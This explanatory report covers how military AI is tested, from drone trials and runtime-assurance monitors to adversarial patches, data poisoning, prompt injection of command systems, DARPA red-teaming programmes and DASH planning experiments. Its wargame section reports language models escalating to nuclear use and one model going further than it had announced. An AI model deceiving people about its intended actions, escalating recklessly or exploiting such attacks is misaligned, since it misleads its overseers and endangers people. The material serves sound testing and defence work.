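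German attack drones have had a mixed record. At a British Army exercise in Kenya in 2025, the start-up Stark launched two of its Virtus drones, and both missed "considerably", according to a source in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reports that a battery malfunction set one on fire on impact. The Spectator reports that the drones missed on all four attempts across trials with British and German forces, and that one lost control and crashed into woodland.

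Stark's competitor Helsing completed its demonstration in Kenya, but its HX-2 drone ran into trouble with a Ukrainian front-line unit. Several HX-2s failed to take off and lacked some of the promised AI features, according to an internal German military presentation reported by Bloomberg and relayed in UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*. Helsing rejected the criticism and told Bloomberg that the officially documented hit rate of the first flights was encouraging (via RBC-Ukraine). A year later, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reported that two German attack drone variants had passed live-fire trials.

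### When a failed test is useful

The makers reply that tests are supposed to produce failures. Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that failures are a "natural – and intentional" part of improving its systems. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports the company's argument that it runs thousands of tests a year, and that large integration events are the right place for problems to surface because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. Anduril cites boats that had to be towed ashore because of a software fault, which was fixed before testing resumed.

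Stark said in an official statement, quoted in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, that progress comes from "testing often, learning quickly". It also told critics that its drones had "crashed a hundred times". After the YFQ-42A crash, the US Air Force similarly said that it would rather take risks in testing than in operations.

This is a good defence of developmental testing, where a team that never sees a failure is probably avoiding difficult conditions. It is weaker for products a company already sells as ready. Reuters notes that Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine before the crashes in Florida. The defence also doesn't address danger to people nearby, which the sailors complained about.

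Anduril calls the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. Two failures would be a good record over 400 comparable flights but a bad one over ten. Anduril also says that an Altius flew successfully two days after the company fixed a launch-tube fault in another trial. One success is weak evidence that the repair worked, because it shows only that reliability is at least 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

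### What a test range has to provide

To learn from a failure, testers need to reconstruct it. An instrumented range has its own radars, tracking cameras and satellite-navigation loggers, which record where everything actually was. The drone's own log is not enough because it contains the position errors the testers are trying to measure. All the clocks also have to agree closely for testers to find the delays in a chain like the one above.

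The drone should record its sensor data, the model's outputs, which software versions were running, and who or what sent each command. The command record could settle the question the Navy left open in June 2025. Recording everything is difficult because uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames per second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour, and compressing it may remove the details that caused the model's error.

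Vendors have to supply test versions of their software that expose internal data and accept artificial faults. Other companies can then connect to these versions before range testing begins. But extra recording can slow a processor, so testers should repeat some trials with the version that soldiers will receive.

Test ranges also need permission to use radio frequencies and airspace. Radio tests can interfere with other users, especially if they include deliberate jamming. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most commercial firms cannot get test space with the conditions their products might face in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to change this.

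The military and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a public dispute over airspace in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the military's use of anti-drone lasers led the FAA to suddenly close airspace in Texas twice within a month. The two sides then arranged laser tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in March to address the FAA's safety concerns. In April the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser had proper safety controls and posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The agencies also signed an agreement on using counter-drone technology within the United States (DefenseScoop, 2026). Had the tests come before the deployment, they could have prevented the closures.

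Targets also have to resemble what the system will meet. *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a problem from an Air Force exercise that a counter-drone trial using only ordinary quadcopters would have missed. Sometimes the target is only data. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jet fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Such a shot can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly, but not that it would hit a real aircraft.

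Finally, testers need a safe way to end a trial. A termination system should have its own radio and power supply, so that it still works if the software under test freezes. Human supervisors can also end a trial early. Wallin says that safety pilots in DARPA's dogfighting tests at first switched off the AI because of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation.

Results from different trials are comparable only if testers measure the same things. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, published common test standards in 2026 and applied them at Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long exercise with commercial counter-drone equipment. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the task force stores the results centrally and uses AI agents to compare products. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt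 Ross, gave the example of asking for a ranking of radars tested over the past ten years, but said the tool is "only as good as the data that goes into it". Most of those tests would predate the common standards, so such a ranking could reflect differences between the tests as much as between the radars.

### Runtime assurance

Since testers cannot find every fault beforehand, engineers may add runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor tracks the machine while a complex controller, such as a learned model, runs it. If the machine approaches a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that stops it, turns it away or levels its wings. The software that overrode unsafe commands on the X-62A in 2024 worked similarly.

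The advantage is that engineers can verify a few rules far more thoroughly than a network with millions of parameters. The rules also stay the same when developers retrain the network. The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed, however. For a drone boat approaching a stationary obstacle, the minimum distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here *v* is the boat's speed, *t* the delay before it starts to slow, *a* its deceleration and *e* the possible error in the measured distance. Suppose a boat travels at 15 metres per second, reacts in half a second, slows by 1.5 metres per second every second and may misjudge the distance by 10 metres. The monitor has to take over at least 92.5 metres away (7.5 + 75 + 10). If the radar data is two seconds old, the boat needs another 30 metres, and a monitor set to 92.5 metres would act too late. A larger margin is safer but stops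 the boat from working close to other vessels.

Runtime assurance protects only against dangers that engineers can express as limits and that the machine can measure. A monitor can keep an armed drone inside a permitted area, but it cannot distinguish an army truck from an ambulance unless it has its own recogniser, which would need the same testing as the drone's main one. If the monitor and the main controller share a faulty sensor, both can be wrong. The backup controller may also depend on faulty software. If it flies a jet through an autopilot that has miscalculated the aircraft's weight, switching to it will not fix the problem.

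Some situations have no safe fallback. A jet that has just taken off, for example, cannot stop. Idling is a reasonable response to bad inputs for a boat on an empty sea, but the 30 boats that idled in May 2025 became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and in July another drone boat ran into a stalled one. Testers therefore need to trigger the fallback deliberately among other moving machines, including some whose own monitors may be taking over at the same time.

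## Testing against an enemy who adapts

The drone boats failed off California even though nobody was trying to make them fail. In war, an enemy will look for the conditions a system handles worst. Snow is no more likely to fall because the truck-spotting drone handles it badly, but an enemy who learns that the drone misses trucks under nets will put more trucks under nets.

This changes which test result matters most. Suppose the army has to choose between two versions of the drone's recogniser, and one truck in ten is normally under a net.

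| Share of trucks found | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 98% | 88% |
| Under nets | 20% | 80% |
| Average with 10% of trucks under nets | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Average with 50% under nets | 59% | 84% |
| All trucks under nets | 20% | 80% |

Version A has the higher average detection rate in normal conditions, but it loses that lead once one truck in seven is under a net. An enemy with enough nets can cut version A's detection rate to 20 per cent, whereas version B's never falls below 80 per cent.

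The army should compare the versions in the worst condition the enemy can create in practice, which is usually milder than the worst imaginable. An enemy could hide every truck by locking it in a barn, but then the trucks would deliver nothing. Nets also cost money and slow a convoy. Average performance still matters, because the drone must work in ordinary weather every day and the enemy may take months to discover its weakness.

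### How an enemy can interfere

Camouflage makes a system miss real targets, and decoys make it report false ones, so testers have to measure both kinds of error. A cheap dummy tank can be worth building even if a drone finds every real tank, because the dummy may draw an expensive missile.

Jamming drowns out radio links or satellite navigation. False navigation signals can be worse, because the drone may keep operating as normal while miscalculating its position. A map-based limit on where it may fly would then give no protection, so testers need to check whether the drone detects the error.

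Manipulated inputs exploit the way a particular model processes data. DARPA (2019) gives the example of a visually altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would still have recognised it. According to a DARPA official in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the military equivalent is a purpose-made sticker that leads a model to classify a tank as a school bus. Unlike good camouflage, such a sticker would not fool an operator who looked at the picture.

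An enemy who can reach the training data can plant a weakness before the model is trained. The model may then lose accuracy in only one environment and still do well on the test range, so more flights on that range would not reveal the weakness. Testers would have to trace where the data came from and try the model elsewhere.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text it reads for an instruction from its user. A command system that summarises intercepted messages and captured documents reads text the enemy wrote, so testers need to check whether misleading passages can change its recommendations.

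### What a red-team assessment consists of

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. Its findings are hard to interpret unless the army settles five things beforehand.

| Element | What it settles | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who the enemy is and what it wants | An infantry brigade that wants its trucks to pass unseen |
| Access | What the team may know, touch or steal | One captured drone, but no training data |
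| Effort | People, time, money and number of attempts | Four people, six weeks and 50 attempts |
| Success criterion | What counts as a successful attack | The drone finds fewer than half the trucks |
| Reporting | What the team records and who receives it | All attempts, including failures, go to the testers and the developers |

A team's success in attacking the model can depend on how much access it has. If it succeeds only with a full copy of the model, secrecy is protecting the drones, and that protection may end when the enemy recovers one.

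A report that a testing team found no failures means little unless it also states how many attempts the team made. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a serious weakness. A team that makes 50 attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of finding it, while an enemy who makes 500 has a 99 per cent chance. If the team's 50 attempts find nothing, it can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only weaknesses that at least 6 per cent of such attempts would expose.

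Even this calculation overstates the drone's reliability, because good attackers learn from each attempt and become more likely to succeed. The result also covers only the methods the team tried. A team with no radio expertise could make 500 attempts with paint and netting without ever testing the drone against jamming.

Many red teams also attack too small a part of the system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current practice focuses on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and surroundings interact. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, find a split between AI and cybersecurity red teams, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning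 the system or agreeing terms before the work began.

Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge, since an attacker will take whichever route is easiest. They acknowledge the objection that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field, because AI differs so much from ordinary software. For weapons, their argument seems the stronger one, because an enemy who can steal an operator's password does not need to design a sticker.

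### GARD and the search for general defences

DARPA started its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Existing defences mostly worked against the particular attacks their designers had in mind, and DARPA's *GARD* sets the goal of defending against broad categories of attack. According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, earlier defences were brittle partly because of weak testing.

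A common mistake is to test a defence only against attacks invented before it. The defence may block all of them and still fail against someone who knows how it works and designs an attack to get round it. A fair test therefore lets the attacker study the defence first.

GARD's most durable products were its testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run the same attacks against different defences and alter the scenario to see whether the results still hold. The programme also released a software toolbox, a dataset for studying printed patterns that mislead object detectors, and a collection of sample defences for evaluators to practise on.

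By March 2024 the GARD programme was winding down, and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That phrase only compares them with other defences, so a commander cannot judge from it how well a protected drone would survive a determined enemy.

Later research suggests that the general problem remains unsolved. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested shirts and trousers printed with patterns intended to hide the wearer from software that detects people. One set of clothes defeated several defences in physical tests. Only two people wore the clothes in those tests, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but even a small trial can disprove a claim that a defence works in general.

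### SABER and operational red-teaming

GARD's researchers could mostly choose their test conditions. On a battlefield, an attacker may not know which model a vehicle uses, and a printed pattern has to work in glare, rain and from changing angles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals, therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how effective attacks will be. Nobody yet knows how close real attacks come to that bound.

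SABER is meant to build an exemplary red team for the Pentagon. The team may combine physical objects, manipulated inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, but its attacks must affect the AI. For example, corrupting the camera data that a vehicle's steering software relies on counts, but hacking the steering directly does not. The team receives no passwords or model files in advance.

The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives to a destination. In the other, it tries to stop small drones from completing reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise includes experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment measures what the red team can do with existing techniques.

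DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment will last at least seven days and that the team will work at four levels of access. These range from "white-box", with full knowledge of the model, to "hidden-box", with the least. Comparing results across these levels should show how much an enemy gains from stealing a model or capturing a vehicle.

Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, explained the scoring to bidders in a presentation of the same name, Bastian (2025). The red team's effectiveness is:

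*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights add up to one. A higher *R* means that the attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres per hour and the team slows it to 12, so that *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. If the team then halves its preparation time and changes nothing else, *R* rises to 2.4. That 20 per cent gain would meet DARPA's target for the third experiment, even though the vehicle is no slower. Commanders will therefore need the three components as well as the combined score.

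Another weakness of the design is that its targets compare the red team with its own first attempt, while DARPA wants to know whether a team with the new tools does better than one without them. Eight months of practice against the same vehicle would probably raise the score even with the old tools. Adding a second team with the same practice but no new tools would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice, but it would be expensive.

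The public record so far contains plans and contracts but no results. HigherGov (2026), a contracts database, lists a SABER award to BAE Systems that drew 51 bids and runs from February 2026 to January 2028. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company with a $4 million contract, still described its field tests as future work. If the original timetable runs from BAE's start date, the ground-vehicle exercise will end in about February 2027 and the drone exercise in about November that year. Outsiders may learn little even then, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

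SABER also leaves out language models, and it assesses vulnerabilities without developing defences. Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already red-teaming language models but was not looking at older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. This division of labour is reasonable for drones but works less well for command systems, because a company that tests a chatbot for the public is unlikely to test how it handles a forged enemy order.

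### What the test manual requires

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires live-fire tests of AI to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Data poisoning means corrupting the data used to build or test a model, and evasion means deceiving the finished model. Interrogation means questioning a model to obtain information. In security research, extraction usually means stealing the model or its training data, but the manual's glossary defines it as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is not an attack.

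Testers must also consider how an enemy could attack the AI through its sensors. Operational test plans have to account for malicious data poisoning, and programmes have to list the measures they will recheck as the threat changes.

These requirements make every programme the manual covers consider adversarial attacks, but they do not specify how much access or time the attackers should get, or what result would count as a failure. One programme could test evasion for two days and another for six months, and both could report that they had tested it. The manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover prompt injection.

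### How quickly countermeasures arrived in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how long a test result stays useful. In March 2024 Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a US congressional subcommittee that Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the figure was 6 per cent. Patt said a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks.

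In May 2024 the Washington Post reported a similar collapse. Confidential Ukrainian assessments showed Excalibur's success rate falling below 10 per cent over a period of months, and Ukraine stopped using the shells. The two accounts differ on how quickly the rate fell. American forces had used Excalibur in combat since 2007, so neither tests nor years of use against enemies with little jamming equipment had shown how it would perform against Russia.

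Another weapon failed from the start. In April 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said a ground-launched version of an air-dropped weapon had not worked in Ukraine, partly because of electromagnetic interference. Press reports identified it as the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb. Reuters reported in March 2025 that an improved version was ready after 19 test firings, so the fix took roughly a year.

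Neither weapon depends on machine learning, and people tend to quote the most dramatic cases. Still, the same contest is shaping AI. Jamming gives drone makers a reason to install recognition software, because a drone that can find its own target does not need a radio link for the final approach. Russian and Ukrainian troops can respond with camouflage, which Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, blamed for the targets that automatic targeting misses. Wrecks can also act as free decoys against any model that, like the Maven algorithms in 2022, cannot tell a destroyed tank from a working one.

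A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters. If the enemy needs *c* weeks to counter a system, and its makers then need *r* weeks to restore it, the system works for this share of the time:

*c* / (*c* + *r*)

If the enemy takes six weeks to develop a countermeasure and the repair takes a year, the system works about 10 per cent of the time. Making the system harder to counter, so that the enemy needs twelve weeks, raises this to 19 per cent. Keeping the countermeasure time at six weeks but cutting the repair time to three weeks raises it to 67 per cent. The formula assumes that a countered system is useless, which is too pessimistic for most equipment. But an army that spends a year making a drone harder to fool may still gain less than one that learns to retrain and retest it within a month.

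### Raising the cost of an attack

Sceptics doubt that any amount of testing can make AI robust against every attack. Sinha and colleagues call AI's vulnerability to manipulated images "unpatchable" because more than a decade of research has brought little progress. A vision model has no faulty line of code to patch, and retraining it against one pattern may leave it vulnerable to another.

The same researchers reply that cybersecurity engineers have dealt for years with weaknesses they cannot patch. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block the known attacks, add safeguards that make new ones harder, and avoid relying on any single component. For the drone, the army could add a thermal camera, so that an enemy has to fool two sensors at once, and have an operator look at each target.

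Testers can measure how much a defence helps. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a training method that helps vehicle detectors resist printed patterns meant to fool them. With a pattern on a car's roof, an undefended model's confidence that it was a car fell to 0.01. Confidence was 0.38 for a model retrained on local images and 0.75 for one trained with the new method.

That is a large improvement, but a drone that reported only detections above 0.8 would still miss the car. The attacker in this test had the training data and the original model, so the result does not show how well the protection would work against an enemy who captures the protected model and designs a new pattern for it. The protected model also did worse than the others on blurred images when nobody was attacking, so an army would face the same choice as between versions A and B.

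A higher cost deters an enemy more when the enemy has to pay it repeatedly. Each truck needs its own net, and each stretch of front needs its own jammers, so if these methods become twice as expensive, the enemy pays the extra every time. A printed pattern may take experts months to design, but then anyone with a printer can copy it. If a thousand drones carry the same model, the pattern may work against all of them. For attacks of this kind, the design cost matters much less than how soon the army would notice the pattern and replace the model.

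Testers can still tell commanders how much time and money it took to defeat the system, which is more useful than a verdict of "robust" or "not robust". For example, they might report that four specialists with a captured drone needed five weeks to cut its detection rate below 50%, and that protecting each truck then cost $200. Commanders can compare those figures with the enemy's resources. The figures are only an upper limit on what the enemy would need, because a cleverer team might have found a faster or less expensive method.

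The cost of an attack is a poor safeguard when a successful one would make a weapon strike the wrong people. An enemy might pay a great deal to make an armed drone hit a hospital, and might then publish the video. The army can reduce that danger with measures that do not depend on the recogniser, such as keeping the drone away from the town or requiring a person to approve each strike. Human approval works only if the person has the time and information to catch the mistake.

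## Testing command systems with wargames and human operators

Officers and testers can catch a command system's mistakes only if they can recognise them, which is difficult because a plan, unlike the label on a photograph of a truck, can't be checked against a known correct answer. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and its command system recommends the northern bridge. Experienced officers might disagree about whether to use that bridge, use the southern one or wait for engineers to build a third. Even if the northern bridge is the best choice, the crossing might fail because the enemy happened to guess right. The result also depends on the brigade's staff, who might improve the plan, reject it or approve it without reading it closely.

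Testers can directly score errors that don't depend on what the enemy does, such as sending a 65-tonne tank over a bridge rated for 40 tonnes. To judge the rest of a plan, they can ask officers to grade it, ideally without telling them which plans came from software. These grades are of little use if the officers disagree. If two officers each approve half the plans and agree on 60 per cent of them, their grades are mostly noise, because they would agree on about 50 per cent if they approved plans at random.

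Public benchmarks rarely address this problem. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that benchmarking studies of language models rose from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. It still calls for many more studies on strategy and military work, and warns of a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster".

### Wargames for exploring and for measuring

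A wargame simulates a conflict without moving real troops. Players on opposing sides make decisions that change what happens next, so the opponent can respond to a plan, unlike in a scripted simulation.

Most wargames are exploratory. A single game can show a brigade's staff a danger they had overlooked, such as the enemy flooding the valley during a river crossing. But it can't show whether the command system helped them, because they might have done equally well or badly without it.

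To measure the system's effect, testers need many games with it and many without, using the same rules, similar players and a scoring method chosen beforehand. Suppose the system raises the staff's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 390 games with the system and 390 without. At one game a day, the trial would last more than two years.

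AI players could make wargames much faster and cheaper. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the US Air Force has asked industry for AI agents to represent "every entity" in a game and to play against each other or against people. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, also suggested building personas of commanders and operators. However, if a persona imitates a Chinese general poorly, even a thousand games against it would show only that a plan beats the persona. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do".

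### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models act as the leaders of eight simulated nations for 14 turns, with one model controlling all eight in each run. They tested five models in three scenarios, ran each combination ten times and scored the nations' actions by severity. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

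*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with human players, which most such studies do not do. The researchers had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and gave the same crisis to OpenAI models of the time. The people and the models agreed considerably on broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This suggests that a model given the persona of an enemy commander may not act accordingly, although newer models may follow such descriptions better.

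The most detailed study since then is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

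| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

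GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. On Payne's escalation scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. All six of its wins came in its eight deadline games, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the evidence is weak because the pattern stood out only after the games were over. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of deadlines and scenarios.

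At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A tester who watched only mild crises would have concluded that Claude reliably did what it announced. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary time pressure as well as scenarios and opponents.

### What the games can show about real use

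These results depend partly on the rules. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins, so a model that makes a concession while its opponent attacks automatically loses territory. The models may have used nuclear weapons so often because they understood how to win. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical rules and leader profiles, so the set-up did not determine their choices. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that any of them would be as aggressive under other rules. Testers could find out by replaying the games with a rule that a country loses its allies if it uses nuclear weapons.

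Another rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower level, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war. If the test log had recorded only outcomes, testers would have wrongly attributed the other two wars to GPT-5.2's choices.

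Payne's tournament also had no human players. He compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Comparing them with officers playing the same game would be fairer, because only real leaders face real deaths. If the officers also used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, the most likely explanation would be the rules of the game.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the rules. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. The researchers then varied only the language of the prompt, a practical concern for a multinational headquarters. Testers could describe the river crossing to the system in twenty different ways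 while keeping the facts the same. If it recommends the northern bridge eleven times and the southern bridge nine times, the staff should give its choice little weight.

The roles in Payne's games also differ from those in a real headquarters. The models lead countries, whereas in the case that Kane and Chaudhry describe, Claude worked for a military staff at Central Command. The games therefore can't show how likely such a staff is to receive reckless advice. They can disprove the claim that a model is always cautious, and they show testers which conditions to vary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control, but it too measures models' tendencies rather than the quality of a staff's decisions.

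### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared software with working military staff in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Companies and a military team build planning tools and test them with operators at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. DASH 2, in July and August 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. DASH 3, in September 2025, was about drawing up courses of action, such as how to strike a distant target or move aircraft from a damaged base.

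| | DASH 2, people | DASH 2, software | DASH 3, people | DASH 3, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce options | about 16 minutes | about 8 seconds | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Number of options | 3 | 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Valid options | similar to software | similar to people | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the DASH 2 times and numbers of options in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) instead reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as people did, so the options were probably counted differently in the two accounts. The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

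In DASH 2, the software's speed advantage depends on whether the time spent checking its options is counted. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but General Claude said that not all the options were viable, so someone had to check them. If an officer spends a minute on each of the ten, the process takes just over ten minutes, which is about 1.6 times faster. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions for ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours.

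The general's example of a bad option was software recommending an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. DASH 3 was a limited test of whether the tools had overcome this weakness, because its simulation did not fully include weather. The organisers announced weather effects, such as closed airfields, themselves.

The large gap between 48 and 97 per cent in DASH 3 gives good reason to think that software can help with this task, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified approximations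 of their usual data.

Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material. The developers of the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form the tool could use. The time of under a minute does not include this preparation, which someone would have to repeat in war as the information changed.

The 97 per cent figure is also the highest score among several tools, so luck may have inflated it. Its precision depends on the number of plans, which the Air Force did not give. If 32 out of 33 plans were valid, for example, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was at least about 86 per cent.

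The judges assessed whether the plans were workable but not how an enemy would respond, so a valid plan might still lose. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software performed each step with 97 per cent reliability, and errors were independent, it would complete all 13 without an error only about 67 per cent of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

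A 2026 experiment came closer to measuring what a tool adds to a crew. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes how crews worked through baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, while software measured each trial. But if crews always did the baseline first, practice alone could improve the later runs, so half should start with the tool. Henley claims that teaming speeds up decisions but gives no figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards problems with "no perfect answer", for which the percentage of valid plans will be a less useful score.

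### The operator as part of the system

When software proposes a plan and an officer approves it, the quality of the decision depends on both the software and the officer. One common problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

The best-known military examples involve Patriot, a US air-defence missile system that used hand-written rules. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that attacks radars, and the battery had received no friendly identification signal. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry summary found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and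 trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit received an order to ready its launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it then fired without a separate human decision.

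The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks, so nearly everything Patriot detected was friendly. The board added that identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

Automation bias explains only part of the Tornado case. The battery also lacked the communications link that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but would still have had little independent information to check the software against.

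Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained crews. But they suggest that a short introductory course could make operators rely too much on a system, and an army should test for this before adopting such a course.

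Distrust can also waste a good system. The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. A test of people and software together therefore has to measure several things:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | Give comparable problems to people alone, software alone and both together |
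| Use of good advice | Count how many sound recommendations the staff accept |
| Rejection of bad advice | Plant faulty recommendations and count how many the staff reject |
| Missed information | Remove an important fact, such as a minefield, and see whether anyone notices |
| Total time | Time the whole process, from receiving the problem to issuing an approved order |
| Workload | Ask operators to rate it, and see how well they handle a second task |
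| Recovery | Switch the software off halfway through a problem |
| Lasting effects | Repeat the test after months of use to see whether skill and attention have declined |

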